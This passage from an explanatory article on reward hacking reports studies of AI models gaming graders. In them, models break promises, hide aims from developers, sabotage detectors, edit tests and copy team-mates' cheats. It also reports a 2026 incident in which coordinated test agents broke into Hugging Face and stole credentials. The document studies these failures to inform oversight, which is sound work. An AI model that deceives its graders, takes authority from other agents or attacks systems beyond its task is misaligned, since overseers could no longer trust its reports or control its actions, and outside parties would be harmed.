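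To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, and note that the original model already favoured the grader. The method is therefore better at showing a change between two versions of a model than at measuring how strongly a single model seeks reward.

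### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from an RL run that made o3 more capable and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and both directions. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. The researchers then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

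The average gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gap changed comparatively little for pairs without the grader, such as users against the leadership. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, which should have widened all the gaps. The increase was clear on short programming tasks and on a task about broken promises, but mixed on two of the other task sets the researchers examined closely.

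In the broken-promises task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the model can complete its work only by using that tool. For this test, the documents present a conflict between honesty and finishing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finishing |
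|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by 68. In one example, which the researchers picked out as striking, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that its work was usually graded on passing tests. It called its own plan "explicit deception" and then carried it out.

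Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as in the 87% case. The documents had their largest effect when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. The model then kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished, so its honesty depended on the grader too. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

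The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short tasks rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the reward-hacking model. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that. This fits the argument that faults in a reward favour models that attend to the grader.

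Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from newer models. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding representation in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so Fable 5 had been earning part of its reward by taking the grader into account.

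### How far the study goes

The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one family of models, and the researchers think other training set-ups might give different results. Most of the tasks were short and simple, unlike the long projects on which a misaligned model could do the most harm. The study compared the grader with only three other parties, so something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the models more.

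The method also changes the model it measures. The researchers assume that the documents altered only the intended beliefs, but they did not compare the original and altered models broadly on unrelated tasks. If a new model showed no gap, it might not seek reward, or the documents might have failed to convince it. Future models might notice that somebody had planted their beliefs, and the method would then stop working.

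The late checkpoint also did not meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. It broke its promise in order to please the grader, but it also finished its task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward. The study's broader definition covers any model whose behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model may behave this way because it values approval for its own sake, or because a good score protects something else it wants, for example by sparing it further retraining. The result is therefore consistent with Turner's prediction, but the prediction is less reassuring than it seemed in 2022, because a model that still finishes its tasks can be dishonest to please its grader.

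### Habit, correlated goal or reward?

A system that games its reward could be doing so for at least three reasons. It may be repeating a habit that was rewarded in training. It may be pursuing a goal that coincided with reward in training, such as reaching the right-hand end of a video game level. Or it may be pursuing the reward itself. All three can produce the same behaviour during training, but they would lead to different behaviour if the circumstances changed.

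| Change | Learned habit | Correlated goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual method stops producing the usual result | Repeats the method | Finds another way to the result | Finds another way if the result still pays |
| The grader starts to reward something else, and the system knows | Carries on | Carries on | Switches |
| Reward becomes available without the result | Ignores it | Ignores it | Takes it |

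In the soccer story, if the coach switched the bonus to completed passes, the players who wanted the money would start passing. To separate players who loved getting shots on target from those who shot out of habit, the coach could put a tall net across the pitch twenty metres from goal. The first group would walk round the net before shooting, while the second would keep shooting into it.

The agent that followed the false expert was not pursuing reward, since it kept following while it observed its losses. It is harder to tell whether the CoinRun agent had a goal or only a habit. It found its way through levels it had never seen, which suggests a goal, but "move right" is so simple that the difference may not mean much. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a fixed rule for reacting. In a small grid world,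 this method correctly classed an agent that headed for the goal's old location as pursuing a goal, and an agent that had memorised a single route as not pursuing one. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

The late o3 checkpoint behaved very differently when its belief about what the grader rewarded changed, and a habit or a correlated goal would not easily explain this. But it did not always choose what it believed the grader rewarded, and a model can have habits, goals and an interest in its score at the same time. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

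The closest test of Turner's definition is whether a model takes the reward without producing the result. Claude's 8 cases in 33,000 are evidence against reward-seeking, at least in an older model. A low rate is weaker evidence when a model thinks about its graders, because a model that recognised the test might leave the reward function alone for the same reason that GPT-5.5 sided with users.

### The four questions

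Training gave the CoinRun agent no way to tell that the coin mattered, because the coin and the wall always appeared together. The late o3 checkpoint had learned what the leadership wanted, and in at least one case recalled it just before acting against it. Reward only shaped the CoinRun agent's behavior, whereas the o3 checkpoints increasingly acted on what they believed would be rewarded, more like players who have read their contract.

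More training on the reward affected the CoinRun agent and o3 differently. More training on the same levels would not have taught the CoinRun agent that the coin mattered, and including a few varied levels helped far more. For o3, more RL coincided with more attention to the grader.

Moving the coin did not change where the CoinRun agent ran, but changing the late checkpoint's belief about the grader cut its broken promises from 87% to 9%. A quick response to a new rule, as when GPT-6 Astra stopped using a chess engine, is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that aims only to satisfy its grader would respond just as quickly. Such a model would also change back if it came to believe that the grader wanted something else.

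## Whether learning to cheat on one task spreads to others

The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in order to score well with a grader, although its training was meant to make it more capable, not less honest. Soccer players seem less likely to carry bad habits that far. If a player dives, we might expect him to waste time too, but not to commit crimes off the field.

A model that has learned to cheat on coding tests could likewise cheat on other scored tasks. It could also start doing harm that earns no score, which would be closer to the bank robbery. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, in which models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

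### Schoolchildren who cheated

In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), they reported that one kind of dishonesty predicted another only weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.23. With that correlation, if half the children cheat in each of two settings, 61.5% of those who cheat in the first also cheat in the second, compared with 38.5% of the rest. Correlations were much higher between similar situations. A single test is a noisy measure of a child's honesty, so the true consistency was probably higher.

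This fits the intuition about the diver and the bank, but it is a poor guide to what training does, because Hartshorne and May compared different children and did not test how rewarding a child for cheating changed the child's other behavior. Researchers can run that test on a model by rewarding it hundreds of times for cheating and comparing it with a copy that had no chance to cheat.

### Anthropic's study

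In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on this question, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They trained a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be cheated. One way to cheat was to end the program with a success signal before any tests had run.

The researchers told the model about these tricks, either by training it beforehand on invented documents that described them or by explaining them in the prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, its misconduct rose on evaluations unrelated to passing coding tasks.

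In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, the model reasoned about hiding its real aims from its developers. When asked to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The sabotage is somewhat related to cheating, since a good detector would catch the model's own cheating. But the model also cooperated with malicious users, which could not have helped it pass a coding test.

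Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, based on human preferences about its chat answers. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the misconduct to zero on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. A soccer club would have a similar problem if it taught its players to be polite in interviews and then judged their conduct on the pitch by those interviews.

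### Permission to cheat

The most surprising result came from changing the instructions but not the reward. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds a sentence to the training prompt saying that the shortcut is allowed, then removes it before testing or releasing the model. During training, the model still takes the shortcut and earns the same reward as before, which makes the shortcut more likely.

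Inoculation reduced the wider misalignment in Anthropic's study by 75% to 90%, even though the model still learned to cheat. The researchers think a language model has already learned to associate reward hacking with bad character from the text it was first trained on. If it then cheats when it shouldn't, training would reinforce the bad character along with the cheating. But a well-behaved assistant could also cheat if the prompt permits it, so in that case training would change the model's other behavior less.

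An inoculation prompt makes the shortcut a permitted strategy, as tactical fouls are in Simon's view. Tripping an opponent stops a counter-attack whether or not the rules allow it, but a player who thinks it is allowed is not learning to ignore the rules.

An invented example illustrates how permission to cheat could limit what a model learns. Suppose the model cheats with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ + c)), where θ is its general tendency to cheat and c is the effect of the prompt.

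| | Ordinary prompt in training | Permission in training |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the training prompt, c | 0 | 6 |
| θ before training | −4 | −4 |
| Cheating at the start of training | 1.8% | 88% |
| θ when cheating reaches 95% | 2.94 | −3.06 |
| Cheating afterwards, under an ordinary prompt | 95% | 4.5% |

Both models cheat equally often by the end of training. But permission already accounted for most of the second model's cheating, so training barely had to change its general tendency to cheat.

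Experiments with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, are consistent with this. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on code that passed the visible test but failed others. With some inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct solutions more often after training than before. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so using different prompts in training and testing does not fully explain the benefit.

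They also found that the prompts that produced the most bad behaviour before training tended to protect best against it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the other, the model had not learned to follow instructions, and none of the prompts made it cheat before training.

Wording can matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

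### When the permission comes back

The calculation assumes that training changes only the general tendency θ. A real model can also learn to react more strongly to the prompt, and then the bad behaviour may return whenever a user writes something similar.

Dubiński and colleagues found this in several fine-tuning experiments. In one, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When tested with the prompt, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. Some also did so when the prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character.

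Reinforcement learning may be safer in this respect because the model learns from its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if the model had written the training answers itself and 21.6% if another model had. In a separate test, including written reasoning in the training data cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic's study used the model's own answers and reasoning, which may partly explain its better result. However, Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

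### School of Reward Hacks

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked whether learning harmless forms of cheating is enough to make a model misbehave more widely. They wrote about a thousand short examples in which a user sets a small task, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and explains the method for judging the result. The assistant then exploits that method. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a smaller version of it and two Qwen models on these examples.

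The models also gamed new tasks. They preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write a reward function for themselves, they tended to write one that gave high rewards for anything. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about a dictatorship, advised a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid being shut down. But *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that only some of the models became misaligned in ways other than reward hacking.

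The main weakness of this evidence is that the models were imitating somebody else's cheating. Training on a thousand answers from a dishonest assistant may cue a model to play that role, a cue that is absent when a model finds a trick during reinforcement learning. The tasks were also short and artificial, and much of the later misbehaviour consisted of words rather than actions. A separate study, *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, found that training on low-harm examples also led to reward hacking that required serious harm and the evasion of oversight.

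### Did other researchers find the same?

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the central part of Anthropic's experiment with Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and described the hacks in the prompt. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it did so almost every time by the end of training. Misalignment rose in those runs as hacking began, but not in the others. With an inoculation prompt, models that hacked scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never hacked.

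Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then praised reward hacking and defended this view in debate. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than a model without the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Being able to recite the permission apparently did not protect the model as well as having it in the prompt when it cheated. A model's stated views may therefore be a poor guide to how later training will affect it.

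The UK's AI Security Institute had less consistent results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained two sizes of the open model Olmo and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The models usually learned to cheat, but wider misconduct varied greatly between models and tests. Among models that learned of the tricks only from documents, the highest overall misconduct score was 12.8%, averaged over six tests. Most of that came from one test, in which a trading assistant could gain influence by falsely accusing a colleague. The model falsely accused the colleague 65% of the time, while a second run of the same model with a different random seed did so 39% of the time.

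Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a varied set of coding tasks without telling them about any tricks, and both models found some by themselves. gpt-oss often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one case it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on new tasks, especially those that resembled the training. But they showed almost no misalignment on Anthropic's six tests for it, except on one that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training.

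Both models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples, so they were not immune to emergent misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the opposite of inoculation and told the models that cheating was evil and forbidden. If cheating against instructions damages a model's character, this should have made the models more misaligned on the other tests. Cheating dropped briefly and then resumed, but the results on the other tests hardly changed. This is only moderate evidence against Anthropic's explanation, because the models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning and may have learned to ignore it.

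| Study | How the models learned of the tricks | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents or prompt | Strong |
| Jose and Stastny | Prompt | Clear, but not with inoculation |
| Golechha and colleagues | Documents, prompt or both | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Their own discovery | Almost none |

The pattern suggests that telling a model about the tricks contributes to the wider misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov think that documents may teach a model to see reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character, whereas a model that finds many different tricks may learn only a set of tools. The studies also used different models, tasks and amounts of training, so the table cannot isolate the effect of telling the model about the tricks. There may be more negative results, since one reader of their post wrote that several earlier attempts to produce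 emergent misalignment this way had failed and were never published.

### A model that does anything for a score

Anthropic's follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), found a narrower but more dangerous kind of spread. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They think normal training could plausibly produce a similar model if Anthropic made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

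In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader and misconduct would not earn a high score. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

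This differs from the 2025 result, in which the model sabotaged research and hid its aims. The later model is like a player who would rob a bank to gain match points, but for no other reason. Such a player would pass most ordinary tests of character, and Qi and colleagues found it very hard to recognise the model's misalignment from normal behavioural tests.

### Removing what the model learned

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's research blog, describes a method that lets a model learn to cheat and then deletes the part that learned it. Only one of the seven researchers worked at Anthropic. The post was probably the source for a story that the trade publication MediaPost ran the next day, in October 2026, headed *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (2026), although the method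 does not teach good behaviour in the usual sense.

The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), describes adding two sets of artificial neurons to a model, one to keep and one to discard. An automatic monitor reads each attempt. If it detects cheating, training changes only the set to discard. Otherwise, training changes both. The model also practises on separate tasks that offer no way to cheat, using only the set to keep. After training, the researchers delete the other set.

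With the new method, the monitor never affects the reward, so the model gains nothing by deceiving it. Penalties for detected cheating give the model a reason to deceive the monitor. In an arithmetic game, the monitor could recognise only one trick, replacing the test with one that always passes. A penalty eliminated that trick, but the model then cheated in about 26% of attempts by removing one of the test's conditions, which the monitor could not detect. With the new method, the model used the detectable trick in up to 38% of attempts, and deleting the extra neurons reduced cheating of every kind almost to zero. In a version of the game without the loophole, the model's success rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

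Undetected tricks may have disappeared because different kinds of cheating share something inside the model. A simpler explanation for the arithmetic game is that the detectable trick already earned full reward, so other tricks could not have increased it.

Inoculation prompting reduced cheating in the same game but did not eliminate it. In a variant where only half the problems allowed cheating, the two methods did equally well. The main experiments used small models and simple monitors, and they measured cheating, not sabotage or other wider misconduct. Coaches have no comparable option, because they can't let a player learn to dive and then remove only that habit.

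### How far the results carry

The strongest objection to the 2025 study is that the researchers supplied the tricks. Models can find tricks on their own. *Steering RL Training* describes a model with only 4 billion parameters that learned within about 100 training steps to overwrite the function that checked its code. But this doesn't show that models become broadly misaligned when they find their own tricks, and Yudelson and Ivanov's models, which also found their own, did not.

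Ordinary training data may already give models knowledge of reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that if just 1% of the example solutions contained reward hacks, a model could learn to reward hack and return to it during later reinforcement learning. Future models will also be trained on many articles about reward hacking, including accounts of these experiments.

The experiments are also artificial in leaving open known loopholes that developers normally try to close. They therefore show what might happen if prevention failed, not how often it fails. Deployed models have also had other training. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper adds that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking itself in reinforcement learning.

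*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the claim in its title. The experiments support this claim best when the larger problem also offers the model a score to win. They give much less reason to expect that a model that edits its tests will also harm people for no reward, although a few models did.

### The four questions

The models often had enough information to know the intended goal. In some prompts, Golechha and colleagues described the tricks and asked the models not to use them. With inoculation, by contrast, the model has permission to cheat, so it is doing what its instructions allow.

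Qi and colleagues' model acted to get the reward, and its reasoning was strongly aimed at satisfying the grader. That explanation fits the Olmo model less well, because nobody had offered it a score for accusing a colleague. The accusation looks more like a side effect of its training.

More optimisation did not reliably make cheating spread further. Jose and Stastny's models became misaligned after 24 training steps of four problems each, while Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned a much wider range of tricks but showed almost no misconduct elsewhere. The information the models already had about the tricks, and the instructions they were given about them, may have mattered more than how strongly training optimised the score.

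One sentence permitting the cheating prevented most of the wider misconduct in Anthropic's study and in Jose and Stastny's, even though the reward stayed the same. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit. A soccer player who hears that shirt-pulling is allowed in Tuesday's practice will usually understand that the permission ends with the session, but a model may learn to treat the wording of the permission as a cue and misbehave when a user writes something similar.

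## Teams of agents: shared rewards, copied shortcuts and the Hugging Face breach

The models described so far mostly cheated alone. A soccer team of eleven is more complicated, because the result doesn't show which players earned it and because players copy each other.

### Goal bonuses and win bonuses

Suppose a match is level in the last minute and the striker has the ball near the goal. If he shoots, he has a 20% chance of scoring. If he passes to a team-mate in a better position, the team-mate has a 40% chance of scoring. Either goal would win the match.

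| Bonus | Striker's expected bonus if he shoots | Striker's expected bonus if he passes |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for scoring a goal himself | $2,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 for each player if the team wins | $2,000 | $4,000 |

The goal bonus favours shooting, although a shot halves the team's chance of winning, and the win bonus favours passing. If the club pays both, with g for a goal and w for a win, the striker shoots when 0.2(g + w) is more than 0.4w, or when g is larger than w. When the two players' chances of scoring are closer, a smaller goal bonus is enough to make the striker shoot. If the team-mate's chance were only 0.25, the striker would shoot whenever g was more than a quarter of w.

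The win bonus has a different weakness, which the economist Bengt Holmström analysed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), before he co-wrote the multitask model. Moral hazard means taking less care because other people bear part of the consequences.

Suppose eleven players split $110,000 equally if they win. Each could raise the team's chance of winning by one percentage point by running harder, but he would dislike the effort as much as losing $300. One player's extra running adds $1,100 to the team's expected bonus, but his share of that is only $100, so he doesn't run harder. If all eleven make the same choice, each saves $300 worth of effort and loses $1,100 in expected pay.

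Holmström showed that no way of dividing the money solves this if nobody can observe effort and the players share exactly what the team earns. Each player would need to gain the full $1,100 from his own running, but eleven players can't each receive the whole pool. An outsider can solve the problem by adding money or holding it back. Here the club could pay each player more than $30,000 for a win, so that one percentage point is worth over $300, and recover the cost through lower basic wages. In Holmström's account, the outsider's main role is to break the link between what the team earns and what the players are paid, and watching the players is secondary.

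### Training several agents on one reward

Engineers who train several agents together face the same choice. If each agent earns a reward only for its own goals, training will favour the striker's shot. A shared reward favours the pass but doesn't show which player's actions earned the reward. In the policy-gradient method, the same team return would scale every player's update. After a win, training reinforces the good pass along with whatever the left-back was doing. When a good pass is followed by a missed shot, which happens 60% of the time in the example, the pass earns nothing.

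These errors average out over many matches, but slowly. If eleven players each add the same amount of independent random variation to the team's return, the return's variance is eleven times what one player would cause. Detecting the effect of one player's habit then takes about eleven times as many matches.

One remedy is to give each agent a difference reward, which is the team's result minus an estimate of what the result would have been if that agent had taken a standard action. If the standard action is to shoot, the pass earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 on average and the shot earns 0. The subtracted part doesn't depend on what the agent did, so the agent still gets the most reward by helping the team. A simulator can replay the moment with the standard action, whereas a coach has to guess how it would have turned out.

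The comparison with Holmström's players is incomplete, because effort itself doesn't reduce a simulated player's reward unless the designer adds a penalty for it. The player may still learn to stand around if noise in the shared reward hides the benefit of running.

### Copying a colleague's shortcut

Agents can also influence each other after training by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

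When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds and gave them a shared file of the code team-mates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a team-mate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The cheats came from live team-mates, so problems that tempted one agent would also have tempted the next, even if it hadn't looked at the file. A later experiment avoided this bias by planting the cheats.

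| Model | Cheating with no accepted cheat in the file | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The headline figures of 94% and 4%, a gap of 90 percentage points, come from gpt-5.6-luna. In the controlled test, one cheat raised that model's rate by 52 percentage points, which is still a very large effect. The effect was even larger for gpt-4.1.

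Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

The file could have encouraged cheating by suggesting that it was allowed or by showing how to do it, and there is evidence for both explanations. When lone agents were told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. When a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. This supports the first explanation, but permission can't account for much of the copying that remained. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats,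 and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Warnings worked better before the cheat had been approved. After an honest team-mate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the file was unlabelled, and 82% when it was labelled "accepted". Similarly, a soccer player who objects to a team-mate's dives probably has less influence once referees have been awarding free kicks for them.

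*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, a second study from November 2026, looked at how agents justify cheating. When a colleague had posted a message in favour of cheating, 13.7% of the agents that cheated described their cheating as normal practice, compared with 3.4% when the colleague had stayed silent. One agent told the user that it was following "the team's established practice".

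Vaid's study has several limits. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so those experiments don't measure how often cheating would arise in ordinary work. The instructions also forbade a method that the automatic check accepted, which gave the agents mixed signals. And agents don't always copy a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, cheating spread from one planted cheat to 30% of agents on one problem when nobody posted warnings, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the other problem.

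### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents cheated together, this time outside any experiment on teamwork. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in the incident that Acemoglu blames on narrow metrics. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires the agent to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of secret data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without direct internet access and with reduced safeguards, to measure the most that the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

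Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. These make up 22% of the test but accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

The agents were working for a test score, but earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI found that agents searched for hidden files and grading code more often during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced these searches. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

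OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May an agent that was missing a file left a note on a shared internal service asking whether other agents had it. Others started leaving notes too, and the service became a message board. OpenAI wiped the board in early July while repairing the service, without understanding the board's importance, and agents had built a new one by 8 July.

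*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR with help from Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's grader would have accepted those flags, but some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them. They spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that OpenAI wasn't running. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, which didn't improve their scores.

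In its first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that most were looking for information about the grader. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. About 60% were mainly interested in the grader and about 30% in solutions or records. These figures are rough because the investigators didn't have time to closely check the classifications, which were made by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

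Messages from other agents clearly influenced some decisions. One agent recognised that its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and over 90% of them joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from passing on private data. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many agents would have attacked on their own, though they could hardly have done so on the same scale.

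Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of free-riding, although Holmström's account would predict a lot of it here. OpenAI scored each agent only on its own task, and a general method of cheating would have helped every agent, including those that did nothing to find it. Yet some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the grader for the rest. One reason may be that many of them thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the forged flag and expected the grader to fail them for it. OpenAI also trains some agents to work in teams, and believes the unauthorised cooperation started as a generalisation from that training.

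### Consequences

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's technical report later stated that agents had run their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

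The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. One of its teams noticed the first message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

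After the breach, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring for such tests and is expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

### Reward hacking or disobedience?

The breach involved both. Attacking Hugging Face was disobedience, because the instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and many agents acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned that the user had authorised an attack on "target server, not HF infra".

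The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped it would help them pass a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. Disobedience doesn't explain that choice of target. Forging the flag was a reward hack that would have worked. The breach was part of a second attempted hack, which failed because the agents were wrong about the grader. In the OpenAI–Apollo study, the late o3 checkpoint likewise broke its promise because of what it believed its grader rewarded. The term "reward hacking" fits less well for agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group.

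A stricter grader might not have helped, because the agents already believed the grader was strict, and that belief kept them going after they had the flag. Removing the impossible tasks would have removed much of the motive, but developers can't always tell which tasks are impossible, so they also need agents that stop when the only remaining ways to score are forbidden.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that when a monitor misses some violations, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles, and more training can make them better at avoiding detection. A defender in soccer can face the same incentive. If a foul prevents 0.18 goals on average but gives away 0.3 when the referee sees it, fouling helps the team whenever the referee sees fewer than 60% of such fouls.

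### The four questions

The agents in both cases had good information about the intended goal. Vaid's agents had the rule in their instructions, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

It is less clear that they all acted to get the reward. Vaid's agents earned nothing for passing, although the "accepted" label may have worked like a reward. Most of the agents in the breach reasoned about their grader, like soccer players who study the bonus rules. But the agents that risked their own scores for the others were more like a striker who passes to a team-mate even though the club pays him only for his own goals. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't have taken that risk unless it thought the score was already lost.

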